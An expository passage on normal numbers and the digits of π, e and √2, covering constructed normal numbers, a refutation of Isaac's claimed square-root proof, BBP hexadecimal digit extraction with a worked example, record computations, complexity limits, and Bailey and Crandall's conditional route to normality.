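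Measure is also only one way to define "most numbers." Topologists call a set comeager, and regard it as large, if it contains the intersection of countably many dense open sets (an open set is dense if every interval, however short, contains part of it). Manai (2026) notes in *Transcendence Meets Normality* that most numbers are not normal by this standard. Any opening string of digits can be followed by enough 7s to bring the share of 7s above nine tenths, and every interval contains a smaller interval of numbers that begin this way. So for each M, the numbers whose share of 7s goes above nine tenths somewhere beyond position M include a dense open set. A number that belongs to all of these sets has a share of 7s above nine tenths at infinitely many positions, so it can't even be simply normal.

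### Numbers built to be normal

Henri Lebesgue and Wacław Sierpiński independently gave the first definitions of particular normal numbers, and Alan Turing later proposed the first algorithm for computing one. The best-known example is a simpler number, 0.123456789101112131415..., which lists the whole numbers in order. David Champernowne proved in 1933 that it is normal in base 10.

We can see why by counting. The numbers from 1 to 999 have 2,889 digits, of which 300 are 7s and 189 are 0s. The numbers from 1 to 999,999 have 5,888,889 digits, of which 600,000 are 7s (10.2%) and 488,889 are 0s (8.3%). There are fewer 0s only because whole numbers don't start with 0. In every other position the ten digits appear equally often, and as the numbers get longer, the first position makes up a smaller share of the digits. The same reasoning works for blocks of digits, since blocks that straddle two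 numbers also become rare relative to those inside one.

The digit frequencies in Champernowne's number converge to one tenth very slowly. Of its first 314 trillion digits, the length of the record computation of π, only about 9.5% are 0s, while the share of 7s in π at that point is almost exactly one tenth. Champernowne's digits are much less evenly distributed than π's over this range, even though only Champernowne's number has been proved normal. Its digits are also easy to predict for anyone who has noticed the pattern.

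Arthur Copeland and Paul Erdős proved in 1946 that writing the primes in order after the decimal point gives a number that is normal in base 10, 0.23571113171923... Their theorem applies to any increasing list of whole numbers that is not too sparse, meaning that for every θ below 1, the list has more than N^θ members up to N once N is large enough. The proof works because few whole numbers have very uneven digits. For any fixed degree of unevenness, fewer than N^θ whole numbers up to N are that uneven, for some θ below 1 and large enough N, so they can't make up much of a denser list. The primes qualify because there are about N/ln N of them up to N. The perfect squares do not, as there are only about √N of them, but Abram Besicovitch had already shown in 1935, by a separate argument, that 0.149162536... is normal in base 10.

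Richard Stoneham's numbers, from the 1970s, come from series instead of lists. The simplest is

α = 1/(3 × 2^3) + 1/(9 × 2^9) + 1/(27 × 2^27) + ...,

which is normal in base 2. If we move its binary point between 9 and 26 places and drop the whole-number part each time, the remainders lie just above 4/9, 8/9, 7/9, 5/9, 1/9 and 2/9, and go through this cycle exactly three times. For shifts of 27 to 80 places they go three times through the eighteen fractions with denominator 27 that don't reduce to ninths. The next stage uses eighty-firsts, and so on, so the remainders fill the interval from 0 to 1 more and more finely. A full proof also has to deal with stopping partway through a cycle.

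David Bailey and Jonathan Borwein showed in 2012 that the same number is not normal in base 6, so a number can be normal in one base and not in another. The first m terms add up to a fraction whose base-6 expansion ends by position 3^m. The next term is too small to affect any digit before about position 1.16 × 3^m, so the digits in between are all 0. For every m, this gives a run of 0s about 16% as long as all the digits before it, which keeps the frequency of 0 from settling at one sixth.

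In all these cases, somebody designed the number or picked it from a family so that its digits could be counted. Manai went much further, giving an algorithm for a number x such that x, x², x³ − 2x and every other non-constant polynomial in x with whole-number coefficients are absolutely normal. Before that, nobody had a concrete example of a number x with x and x² both normal. But this number was also designed for the purpose, and the algorithm takes exponential time or worse.

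One way to prove that π is normal would be to start from a number known to be normal, such as Champernowne's, and reach π by steps that preserve normality, but very few steps do. Donald Wall proved in 1949 that a normal number stays normal when multiplied by a non-zero rational number or added to any rational number, so π, 2π and π/7 + 3 are either all normal or all non-normal. Dayan, Ganguly and Weiss proved that multiplying by any irrational number makes some normal number non-normal, and Manai gives a streamlined version of their proof. Manai also shows that the same is true of squaring, taking roots and all other sufficiently smooth nonlinear operations.

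### What is known about π, e and √2

Nobody has proved that π, e or √2 is normal, or even simply normal, in any base. Manai calls the problem "wide open" for e and π. Nor has anyone proved that each of the ten digits appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of any of the three. At least two digits must, because an expansion that ended in the same digit forever would represent a fraction. No known theorem rules out that π consists entirely of 4s and 9s from some point after the 314 trillionth place. No general result about π's digits establishes the popular claim that everyone's birthday and phone number appear somewhere in π, although computers have found many short strings.

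In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes them as solving 372 major open problems, under a tenth of those the model tried. Cook (2026), in *Irrationality exponent of π*, explains that one of them proves π has irrationality exponent 2, the same as almost every real number. This means that for any power m above 2, only finitely many fractions p/q lie within 1/q^m of π. As far as published accounts show, the collection contains no result on the normality of π, e or √2.

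The exponent does limit how long a run of one digit can be. Suppose the L digits of π after position N are all 0s. Cutting π off at position N gives a fraction with denominator 10^N that lies within 1/10^(N+L) of π. Under the previous best bound on the exponent, about 7.1, L could be up to about six times N. With an exponent of 2, L can be at most slightly more than N once N is large enough. Normality would require much more, that L become a vanishing fraction of N.

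An exponent of 2 would not do much to show that π is normal either. Placing the Thue–Morse sequence, a pattern of 0s and 1s, after a decimal point gives 0.0110100110010110.... Yann Bugeaud proved in 2011 that this number has exponent 2, but it isn't normal in base 10 because its only digits are 0 and 1. Champernowne's number is normal in base 10 and has exponent 10. So numbers can have either property without the other. Multiplying a number by a nonzero fraction doesn't change its exponent, and π's exponent is less than 10, so π is not a fraction times Champernowne's number. We therefore can't use Wall's theorem to deduce that π is normal from the proof that Champernowne's number is.

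Unlike π and e, √2 is an algebraic number, meaning a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients (in this case, x² − 2). Borel conjectured in 1950 that every irrational algebraic number is absolutely normal, and *The exponent 1/4 in three complexity bounds* (2026) describes this as the common expectation today. What has been proved is much weaker than the conjecture.

One of them concerns how many 1s there are in binary. In 2004 David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Richard Crandall and Carl Pomerance proved that the first N binary digits of √2 include at least on the order of √N 1s. A bound of this size has a short proof:

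1. Cut √2 off after N binary places and call the result T. If T has m 1s, counting the one before the point, it is a sum of m different powers of 2.
2. Multiplying out T² gives m squares and m(m − 1)/2 doubled products. Each of these is again a power of 2, so T² is a sum of m(m + 1)/2 powers of 2. It therefore has at most m(m + 1)/2 1s, because a carry replaces two 1s with a single one.
3. But T² is less than 2 by under 1/2^(N−2), so in binary it begins 1.111... with at least N − 2 1s after the point.
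4. So m(m + 1)/2 is at least N − 1, and m is at least about √(2N).

For the first million binary digits of √2 after the point, this guarantees at least 1,413 ones. If √2 is simply normal in base 2, we should expect about 500,000. Step 3 of the proof uses the equation x² = 2, and π satisfies no such equation. The most we can get from π's irrationality exponent is that, far enough along, each new 1 comes at most slightly more than twice as far out as the last. This guarantees only on the order of log N ones among the first N digits. Manai suspects that if algebraic numbers are normal, the reasons are very different from those for e and π.

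Another way to measure progress is to count how many different blocks of n digits appear. A number that is normal in base 10 has all 10^n of them. Marston Morse and Gustav Hedlund showed in 1938 that any irrational number has at least n + 1, which for n = 10 guarantees only 11 of the ten billion possible blocks. For irrational algebraic numbers, Boris Adamczewski and Yann Bugeaud proved in 2007 that the number of blocks divided by n grows without limit. So √2, for example, has more than 1,000n different blocks of length n once n is large enough. Their result implies that no finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can produce the digits of √2 from their positions, which settled an old question of Alan Cobham's.

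*The exponent 1/4 in three complexity bounds* calls the known lower bounds "barely above linear". Bugeaud and Jan-Hendrik Evertse refined the theorem in 2008 by a factor of (log n)^η, for any η below 1/11, and at n = 10^100 that factor is still less than 2. Even a much better bound of this type would not show how often each digit appears. An expansion using only 4s and 9s can contain 2^n different blocks of length n, far more than linear, and still leave out the other eight digits.

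### Isaac's claimed proof for square roots

For about twenty years there was a claimed proof of a much stronger result, first posted in 2005 by Richard Isaac, a mathematician at the City University of New York. His paper *On the simple normality to base 2 of √s* argues that the square root of every whole number s that is not a perfect square is simply normal in base 2. This would mean that 1s make up half of the binary digits of √2 in the long run.

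Isaac's argument depends on a condition he called Condition (TU). It concerns how often 1s appear in the binary digits of √ν, where ν is an irrational number between 0 and 1. Under this condition, the upper limit of that frequency depends only on the tail of ν, so changing finitely many digits of ν doesn't change it. The condition must also hold if we check the frequency only at some chosen series of positions.

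If we grant the condition, the rest is short and correct. For √2, consider the numbers 1 − √2/16 and (√2 − 1)/4. Their squares are

1 + 1/128 − √2/8 and 3/16 − √2/8,

which differ by 105/128. That difference has a finite binary expansion, so the two squares have the same digits from some place on, and by the condition their roots have the same frequency of 1s. But apart from a shift and a few digits at the start, (√2 − 1)/4 has the digits of √2, and 1 − √2/16 has those digits with 0s and 1s swapped. If the frequency of 1s in √2 approaches a along some series of positions, then a = 1 − a, so a is one half. Since this is true for every such series, the frequency itself converges to one half.

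The condition is the hard part, because changing a single digit of a number can change digits all the way along its square root. In binary, 0.01 is a quarter and its root is 0.1, but changing the first digit gives 0.11, whose root is 0.11011101... and never ends. Isaac tried to show that such changes average out, using the calculus of finite differences, a discrete version of ordinary calculus. Some readers found the argument hard to follow, and Isaac (2011) offered a shorter one in *On a sufficient condition that √s is simply normal to base 2*. He thought it reasonable to suspect that changing one digit would have little effect on digit frequencies far out.

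Stephan (2026), in *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false*, gives two proofs that this suspicion is wrong. The first assumes the condition and derives a contradiction. Take any irrational number between 1/2 and 1 whose square has a finite binary expansion. If the condition holds, a version of Isaac's pairing argument shows that 1s make up at least two fifths of the number's first n binary digits for infinitely many n. Stephan then builds a number x by adding 1s one at a time, so far apart that their frequency tends to 0. At each stage x has only finitely many 1s, so the two-fifths result applies to √(x² + 1/4), and he places the next 1 far enough out to leave the digits that show this unchanged. The final x² and x² + 1/4 have the same tail, but the frequency of 1s tends to 0 in x and keeps returning to at least two fifths in √(x² + 1/4).

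This proof doesn't produce an actual counterexample, since Stephan builds x using an assumption that turns out to be false, but the second proof does. It uses a random number ω, with every third binary digit set by a fair coin toss and all the others set to 0. In the long run, at most a third of the digits of ω are 1s, and the same is true of ω/2. Known theorems about random numbers of this kind imply that √(ω²/4 + 1/4) is simply normal with probability 1. The numbers ω²/4 and ω²/4 + 1/4 have the same tail, but the frequency of 1s is at most one third in the square root of the first and one half in the square root of the second. The proof checker Lean verified both proofs, the second one with two published theorems as assumptions.

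So neither of Isaac's arguments for the condition can be right. Stephan points out that the condition holds for almost every ν, by Borel's theorem, because the roots on both sides are then almost always normal. That doesn't help with √2, for the same reason that Borel's theorem doesn't help with π. Assuming the condition only for the pair of squares that the proof uses doesn't help either, because the condition holds for that pair if and only if √2 is simply normal. This is the claim that Isaac set out to prove, and Stephan lists it as still open.

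## Computing a distant digit and what it costs

To know a particular digit of π, one has to compute it, and for a long time that seemed to require computing all the earlier digits too. According to *History of the formulas and algorithms for pi* (2008), the brothers Jonathan and Peter Borwein claimed in 1989 that a single binary digit of π could be no easier to find than all the digits before it.

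In 1995 Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, noticed something about an old series for the natural logarithm of 2:

log 2 = 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 4) + 1/(3 × 8) + 1/(4 × 16) + ...

Because the kth term has 2^k in its denominator, they could find binary digits of log 2 at any position without finding the ones before. They then looked for other constants with a series like this. Bailey (2006), in *The BBP Algorithm for Pi*, recounts that Plouffe searched for one for π using a program that Bailey had written. The program ran PSLQ, an algorithm by Helaman Ferguson that looks for integer relations. Given a list of real numbers to many decimal places, PSLQ looks for whole numbers, not all 0, such that multiplying each item on the list by its whole number gives a total of 0. If the list contains π and a few suitable series, a relation of this kind is a formula for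 π. The search took months of computing, according to *On the genesis of BBP formulas* (2019), and produced

π = Σ 16^(−k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)],

where k runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe published this series, now called the BBP formula, in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants* (1996). PSLQ had shown only that the two sides agree to many decimal places, but the proof is easy. Each fraction in the series is a multiple of the integral of a power of x, and adding these up gives the integral of (16y − 16)/(y^4 − 2y^3 + 4y − 4) from 0 to 1. Partial fractions split that into logarithms, which cancel, and an arctangent term, which equals π.

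### Extracting one hexadecimal digit

Write S₁ for the sum of all the fractions 1/(16^k × (8k+1)), and S₄, S₅ and S₆ for the sums with 4, 5 and 6 in place of the 1. The formula is then π = 4S₁ − 2S₄ − S₅ − S₆. To find the hexadecimal digit that follows the first d digits after the point, we do the following:

1. Multiply everything by 16^d. This moves the point d places to the right, so the digit we want is now the first one after it. Only the fractional part matters from here on, and we can discard whole numbers whenever they turn up.
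2. The terms of S₁ are now 16^(d−k)/(8k+1). As long as k is at most d, the numerator is a whole number. Replace it with its remainder on division by 8k+1, which changes the fraction only by a whole number. Do the same for the other three sums.
3. Add a few of the terms with k greater than d. They are small already, and each is less than a sixteenth of the one before.
4. Combine the four sums as the formula requires and keep the fractional part, adding a whole number if the result is negative. Multiply by 16. The whole-number part is the digit.

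Step 2 reduces the work. The number 16^1,000,000 has about 1.2 million decimal digits, but we can find its remainder when divided by a small number without writing it out. Bailey illustrates the method with 3^17. Squaring 3 four times gives 3^16, and one more multiplication by 3 gives 3^17, so five multiplications replace sixteen. If we take the remainder after every multiplication, no number exceeds the square of the denominator. An exponent of a million takes fewer than forty multiplications.

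For d = 3, the answer should be F, the fourth hexadecimal digit of π after the point, since π = 3.243F6A88.... In the table, each numerator has been replaced by its remainder on division by the denominator. For example, 256 = 28 × 9 + 4, so 256/9 becomes 4/9.

| k | 16^(3−k) | S₁ | S₄ | S₅ | S₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4096 | 0/1 | 0/4 | 1/5 | 4/6 |
| 1 | 256 | 4/9 | 4/12 | 9/13 | 4/14 |
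| 2 | 16 | 16/17 | 16/20 | 16/21 | 16/22 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/25 | 1/28 | 1/29 | 1/30 |
| Terms from k = 4 on | | 0.001994 | 0.001830 | 0.001781 | 0.001734 |
| Fractional part of the total | | 0.427615 | 0.170877 | 0.690476 | 0.714721 |

The combination is

4 × 0.427615 − 2 × 0.170877 − 0.690476 − 0.714721 = −0.036491,

and adding 1 gives 0.963509. Sixteen times this is 15.416, and the digit with value 15 is F. We can go on in the same way with what is left over. Sixteen times 0.416 is 6.66, and sixteen times 0.66 is about 10.5, so the next two digits are 6 and A.

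### Where rounding can go wrong

The digit is F when the fraction is at least 15/16 (0.9375) and less than 1. Our 0.9635 is far enough from both limits that small errors don't change the digit. If we round every fraction in the first four rows to two decimal places and ignore the later terms, we get 0.94, which only just gives an F, and the next digit becomes 0 instead of 6. If we round to one decimal place instead, we get 0.6 and the digit 9.

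Computing a more distant digit means adding many more fractions, each with its own rounding error. Sze (2010), in *The Two Quadrillionth Bit of π is 0!*, considers computing the quadrillionth bit (binary digit) of π in 64-bit arithmetic. The computation adds about 7 × 10^14 fractions, each wrong by at most 2^(−53). If all the errors had the same sign, they could total about 0.078, enough to make even the third bit wrong. In practice, about 28 bits are correct because most of the errors cancel. To explain this, Sze treats the errors as independent random numbers and calculates a 97.2% probability that their total stays below 2^(−28). Since the formula and the program determine every error, this probability expresses logical uncertainty.

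Even a tiny total error can change several digits where there is a run of 0s or Fs. Sze computed the bits from position 10^15 + 53 onward in 64-bit arithmetic and got D36116FA... in hexadecimal, but the correct digits are D3611709.... The error was less than 2^(−28), but it turned 70 into 6F, just as underestimating 0.7001 by 0.0002 gives 0.6999.

The usual safeguard is to run the computation twice, at neighbouring positions, and accept only the digits on which the two runs agree. Moving the starting point by one place changes all the remainders, so the same error is unlikely to occur in both runs. *Distant decimals of π* (2017) provides a stronger guarantee, a computer-checked proof that one version of the algorithm returns the right digit, allowing for rounding errors. The paper computes the billionth hexadecimal digit of π with a program verified in this way.

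The remainders must also be exact. Bailey found that a simple program using 64-bit floating-point numbers works only up to about d = 11.8 million. Beyond that, the square of 8d + 6 is too large to store exactly, so the program needs a number format with more bits.

### Time and memory

To reach position n, the algorithm adds about 4n fractions. Computing each one takes on the order of log n multiplications, using numbers whose length is on the order of log n digits. With schoolbook multiplication, the total work is at most of order n(log n)³, which grows slightly faster than n. The memory needed is only of order log n, since the program can discard each fraction after adding it to the running total.

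Sze's running times show this growth. Computing about a thousand bits took 121 days of processor time at the trillionth position, 4 years at the ten trillionth and 37 to 40 years at the hundred trillionth. Because the fractions can be added in any order, thousands of machines can share the work with little communication between them.

Bailey and colleagues point out that their algorithm is asymptotically slower than the best methods for finding all the first n digits, by a factor of log log log n. They thought a single digit might well take as much work as all the digits before it, though this would probably be very hard to prove. If it does take that much work, the Borweins' 1989 claim was right about running time. The new algorithm's advantages are that it needs very little memory and runs on ordinary arithmetic.

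The record computation of 314 trillion digits used a series that David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in 1988. Each term adds about 14 correct decimal digits, so roughly 22 trillion terms are enough. The program has to combine them into numbers trillions of digits long, and multiplying such numbers quickly takes a lot of storage. According to Razeto and Rossi, the machine read and wrote more than 240 pebibytes of data during the run.

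*12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* describes an earlier record computation that took 94 days on a machine with twenty-four three-terabyte disks for the working data. A separate check with a BBP-type formula took 46 hours. It produced only a few digits, but they were enough to test the end of the long run, where an earlier mistake would probably have shown up. Such checks are now the main practical use of digit extraction. The rules in *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a page about the program behind recent records, require anyone who makes only one full computation to confirm its last hexadecimal digits with a BBP run.

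Later formulas have made extraction faster by constant factors. In 1997 Fabrice Bellard found one that, by Bailey's estimate, is about 43% faster than the original. Smith (2026), in *A faster algorithm for extracting hexadecimal digits of π*, rearranges a series that Leonhard Euler wrote down in 1779, grouping fractions with the same denominator. For example, a program can add four remainders with denominator 13 before dividing by 13 once. Smith's program takes nearly 40% less time with this series than with the best previous formula he had found. Schiessl (2026), in *A rational series expansion of the Arctangent*, gives a way to generate a new binary formula for π/4 from every natural number. All of these formulas still need a number of terms proportional to the digit's position.

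### The furthest digits anyone has extracted

Bailey and colleagues started the series of records by computing the ten billionth hexadecimal digit on idle NASA workstations. In 1998 Colin Percival, a 17-year-old student at Simon Fraser University, started PiHex, which used spare computer time that volunteers lent over the internet. It reached the quadrillionth bit in 2000. Sze doubled that distance on a cluster at Yahoo. Ed Karrels then reached the eight-quadrillionth place with graphics processors, as Swider reports in *Nvidia GPUs help Pi researcher calculate eight-quadrillionth place*. Takahashi (2016) went much further with a supercomputer that the universities of Tokyo and Tsukuba run jointly.

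| Year | Who | Position | Digit found there | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe | 10^10, hexadecimal | 9 | Idle time on workstations |
| 1997 | Bellard | 10^12, binary | 1 | 180 days of processor time over 12 days |
| 2000 | PiHex | 10^15, binary | 0 | 250 processor-years on 1,734 machines |
| 2010 | Sze | 2 × 10^15, binary | 0 | 503 processor-years over 23 days |
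| 2016 | Takahashi | 10^17, hexadecimal | A | 320.5 hours on 512 nodes, plus a check of the same size |

Takahashi's digit is about 200 times as far out as Sze's, counted in bits, and about 380 times as far out as the end of the 314-trillion-digit computation, which corresponds to 261 trillion hexadecimal digits. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a more distant digit of π.

The evidence for Takahashi's A is that his two runs, which started one place apart, agreed on 23 consecutive digits. Random errors would almost never produce such a match, but both runs used the same formula, program and type of machine, so a mistake common to both remains possible. The evidence for the quadrillionth bit is better in this respect, because Sze's separately written program gave the same digits around that position as PiHex. A credence very close to 1 seems right in both cases. A reader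 can have it without knowing any of the surrounding digits, and in Takahashi's case nobody has computed those beyond the short stretch his runs covered.

### Decimal digits and other constants

None of these records helps with the 10^17th decimal digit of π. To find the decimal digit that follows the first n, we need the fractional part of 10^n × π. If we use the BBP formula, its terms contain 10^n/16^k, which is a whole number only when k is at most n/4. The terms don't become small until k is about 0.83n. Between those values of k, the denominators contain powers of 2 that can have more than n bits, so we would be working with enormous remainders and lose the formula's advantage.

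A series with 10^k instead of 16^k would solve the problem. Some constants have one, such as log(9/10), which equals −(1/10 + 1/200 + 1/3000 + ...). Bailey and colleagues used this series to compute the constant's decimal digits at the ten billionth position. They also searched for a similar formula for π in every base from 2 to 128, with up to 32 fractions per term and coefficients limited to about a trillion, and found none outside base 16. *On the genesis of BBP formulas* notes that no formula for π is known even in base 3, although π² has one there. Zudilin (2024) offers the method in *A BBP-style computation for π in base 5* as a joke.

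Many BBP-type series for π come from arctangent identities in the style of John Machin, such as π/4 = 2 arctan(1/3) + arctan(1/7). David Borwein, Jonathan Borwein and William Galway proved in 2004 that π has no series of this Machin type in any base that is not a power of 2. This rules out the most natural candidates for a base-10 series, but more complicated ones could still exist.

Meanwhile there is a slower way to extract decimal digits. Plouffe (1996), in *On the computation of the nth decimal digit of various transcendental numbers*, starts from the series

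π + 3 = Σ n × 2^n × (n!)²/(2n)!,

where n runs from 1 upward. The denominators grow quickly, but Plouffe splits each fraction into several with small denominators, just as 1/20 is 1/4 − 1/5. This works because (2n)!/(n!)² is a product of prime powers that are all at most 2n. After the split, he can take remainders as in the BBP algorithm. Every term breaks into many pieces, however, and reaching the nth digit takes time of order n³(log n)³. Plouffe himself considered the method more theoretical than practical. Bellard soon reduced the time to order n², and Xavier Gourdon later got it slightly below that. For the millionth digit, n² is a trillion, so anyone with enough memory does better to compute all the digits.

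Log 2 is much like π. Its binary digits are easy to extract, but Bailey and colleagues listed extracting its decimal digits as an open problem. They could extract binary digits of the logarithms of all whole numbers from 2 to 22, but not of log 23. Nobody knows a BBP-type series for e in any base, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2011) conjecture in *The Computation of Previously Inaccessible Digits of π² and Catalan’s Constant* that none exists. Nobody has found a BBP-type series for √2 either, and in practice finding a distant digit means computing the root up to that digit. But Samir Datta and Rameshwar Pratap showed in *Computing Bits of Algebraic Numbers* that, in theory, memory of order log n is enough to compute the nth bit of any fixed real algebraic number, including √2.

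### Why the googolth digit stays out of reach

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Here the input is the position of the digit we want. A googol, 10^100, is written with 101 digits, so a method that took the cube of the length would need about a million steps to find the digit at that position. The calculation for 1/7 is fast in this sense, but every known method for π needs on the order of 10^100 steps or more.

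The BBP algorithm could look for the googolth hexadecimal digit using numbers of fewer than a thousand bits each, which any cheap computer could store, but at the speed of Takahashi's 512 nodes the run would take over 10^81 years. Decimal is worse, because someone would have to either store a googol digits and take somewhat more than 10^100 steps, or use little memory and take a number of steps not far below 10^200.

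The claim that little memory is enough took some time to prove. Bailey and colleagues had noticed that they might not be able to determine a digit if a long run of 0s or of the highest digit followed it, as with Sze's 6F and 70, but they said this does not happen in practice. Yap (2010), in *Pi is in Log Space*, saw that without a limit on such runs, there is no limit on how many further terms a program may have to examine, or on how precisely it must add them. Yap completed the proof with a bound K on π's irrationality exponent, which for large n limits a run of equal bits starting near position n to at most about (K − 1)n bits.

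Yap's algorithm therefore needs only about 2(K − 1)n bits of precision. That is too much to store in memory of order log n, so the algorithm recomputes each bit when needed. It adds the terms of the series in binary, column by column from the right, and stores only the carry. The leftmost column gives the digit. Recomputing the bits makes the algorithm slower than an ordinary BBP program, but Yap used it to prove that the nth bit of π can be computed in memory of order log n. He used the bound K = 7.6804, which requires about 13n bits of precision. With the exponent 2, which an AI model proved in 2026, slightly more than 2n would be enough. This shortens the computation by a constant factor but doesn't change how its running time grows with n.

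Yap's proof covered only binary digits because it needs a BBP-type series. In *On the Complexity of Algebraic Numbers, and the Bit-Complexity of Straight-Line Programs* (2023), Allender, Balaji and colleagues extended the result to every base, including 10, by proving that even very simple circuits can carry out the divisions involved. They don't suggest running their algorithms, and because the result concerns memory, it doesn't make computing the googolth digit any more feasible.

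The results on memory suggest that it would be extremely hard to prove that no fast method exists. Memory of order log n is enough to compute the nth bit of π, and log n is proportional to the length of n when written down. The question "is the nth bit of π a 1?" is therefore in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a power of the input's length. If PSPACE were equal to P, the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method, there would be a fast method for π. A proof that there is none would therefore show that P and PSPACE differ, which most experts believe but which has remained unproved for half a century. No result announced in 2026 appears to have settled it.

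The proof would have to show even more. Allender and colleagues place the bits of π in the counting hierarchy, a part of PSPACE built from a class called PP. Problems in PP ask whether more than half of a huge set of candidates pass a quick test. If all such problems had fast methods, so would everything in the hierarchy, including the bits of π. A proof that the googolth digit is hard in this sense would therefore also prove that some problem in PP has no fast method.

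By comparison, people can prove very little about how hard digits are to compute. For irrational algebraic numbers such as √2, Allender and colleagues have no lower bounds. They can't even rule out that circuits of a fixed depth, too weak to tell whether a string has an even number of 1s, could find the nth bit from the digits of n. They strongly conjecture that they couldn't, but say there is no evidence for this. So the assumption behind Garrabrant and colleagues' 10%, that there is no efficient way to guess a distant digit, rests on the failure of everyone who has looked for a shortcut. A bounded reasoner has good grounds to expect that she won't find one before she has to bet, but she can't be certain that none exists.

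## A conditional route from digit formulas to normality

Digit-extraction formulas suggested a way to study all the digits of π together, although distant digits still take a lot of computation. In *On the Random Character of Fundamental Constant Expansions*, Bailey and Crandall (2001) proved that π and log 2 are normal in base 2 if a conjecture they called Hypothesis A is true. They started from the fractional part left after moving the point n places, which is what the extraction algorithm computes. A number is normal in a given base exactly when these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

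### The iteration for log 2

Multiplying the series log 2 = 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 4) + 1/(3 × 8) + ... by 2^n moves the binary point n places and turns the kth term into 2^(n−k)/k. Let x_n be the fractional part of the sum of the first n terms, and let the tail t_n be the sum of the later terms. The remainder of log 2 after n places is then x_n + t_n, minus 1 if the total reaches 1.

Going from n − 1 to n doubles every term in the first group and adds one new term, 1/n. So we can compute x_n from x_(n−1):

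x_0 = 0, x_n = (2x_(n−1) + 1/n) mod 1,

where "mod 1" means that we drop the whole-number part. The tail is 1/(2(n+1)) + 1/(4(n+2)) + ..., which is always less than 1/(n+1).

| n | x_n | As a decimal | Remainder of log 2 after n places | Next bit according to x_n | Next bit of log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.773 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.545 | 0 | 1 |
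| 4 | 11/12 | 0.917 | 0.090 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/30 | 0.033 | 0.181 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7/30 | 0.233 | 0.361 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 64/105 | 0.610 | 0.723 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 289/840 | 0.344 | 0.446 | 0 | 0 |

The next bit is 1 if the number is at least one half. In the fourth row, adding the tail of 0.174 to x_n gives 1.090, which wraps around to a remainder of 0.090. So x_n and the remainder look far apart on the interval, but they are close together if we join its ends to make a circle.

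Bailey and Crandall found that the iteration gives the wrong bit at 15 of the first 200 positions, but at only one between positions 5,000 and 8,000. An error happens only when x_n is below 1/2 or 1 by at most t_n. If the x_n are spread evenly, the chance of an error at position n is about 2/n, so we should expect about one error between positions 5,000 and 8,000. The sum of 2/n over all n is infinite, so we should also expect errors to continue forever.

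The argument needs only that the tail shrinks to 0, so these errors don't affect it. If a sequence of points spreads evenly and we move the nth point by an amount that tends to 0 as n grows, the new points spread evenly too. So log 2 is normal in base 2 if and only if the x_n spread evenly. This equivalence is a theorem and does not depend on Hypothesis A.

### What Hypothesis A says

Some similar iterations do not spread evenly. If we replace 1/n with (n+2)/(n(n+1)), the iterates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, approaching 1, which is the same point on the circle as 0. The corresponding series, with terms (n+2)/(n(n+1)2^n), adds up to exactly 1. Under Hypothesis A, an iteration of this kind either settles down like this or spreads evenly.

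To state it exactly, let b be a whole number from 2 up, and let p and q be polynomials with integer coefficients. Suppose that p is not the zero polynomial, that its degree is lower than that of q, and that q(n) is not 0 for any positive whole number n. Set x_0 = 0 and

x_n = (b × x_(n−1) + p(n)/q(n)) mod 1.

According to Hypothesis A, the sequence x_n then either is equidistributed (evenly spread) or has a finite attractor. A finite attractor is a finite set of points such that, for every ε > 0, all the x_n from some index on lie within ε of a point in the set, measured around the circle.

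Normality follows in five steps:

1. Let θ be the sum of the series p(n)/(q(n) × b^n), with n starting at 1. As with log 2, the remainder of θ after n base-b places is x_n plus a tail.
2. The fractions p(n)/q(n) tend to 0 because q has the higher degree, so the tail tends to 0 too. The x_n therefore have a finite attractor exactly when the remainders of θ do.
3. If the remainders have a finite attractor, θ is rational. Each shift by one place multiplies a small distance from the attractor by b, so a remainder that narrowly missed it would soon be far away. From some place on, the remainders must land exactly on the attractor and go round it in a cycle, which makes the digits repeat.
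4. If θ is irrational, there is no finite attractor, so by Hypothesis A the x_n are equidistributed.
5. The remainders of θ are then equidistributed too, so θ is normal in base b.

Log 2 is irrational, and its series has b = 2, p(n) = 1 and q(n) = n, so under the hypothesis it is normal in base 2. It also equals 6 times the sum of 1/((2n−1) × 9^n), which would make it normal in base 9 and therefore in base 3. Bailey and Crandall draw the same conclusion in base 2 for ζ(3), the sum of 1/n^3 over the positive integers. For ζ(5), the sum of 1/n^5, they found a series in base 2^60 whose polynomials have degrees 590 and 595, so under the hypothesis ζ(5) is either rational or normal in base 2. *Words and Transcendence* (2009) also lists log 3, which has a series in base 4.

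### The iteration for π

For π, we put the four fractions of the BBP formula over a common denominator:

x_n = (16x_(n−1) + (120n² − 89n + 16)/(512n⁴ − 1024n³ + 712n² − 206n + 21)) mod 1.

The corresponding series sums to π/16, so x_n approximates the fractional part of 16^(n−1)π. The first four iterates are 0.1333, 0.2628, 0.2464 and 0.9627, and the corresponding fractional parts are 0.1416, 0.2655, 0.2477 and 0.9635. Since π is irrational, Hypothesis A would make π/16 normal in base 16. By Wall's theorem, π would then be normal in base 16, and therefore in base 2.

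Multiplying each of those iterates by 16 and keeping the whole-number part gives 2, 4, 3 and F, which are the first four hexadecimal digits of π after the point. Bailey and Crandall computed more than 100,000 digits this way, found no mismatches, and conjecture that there are none.

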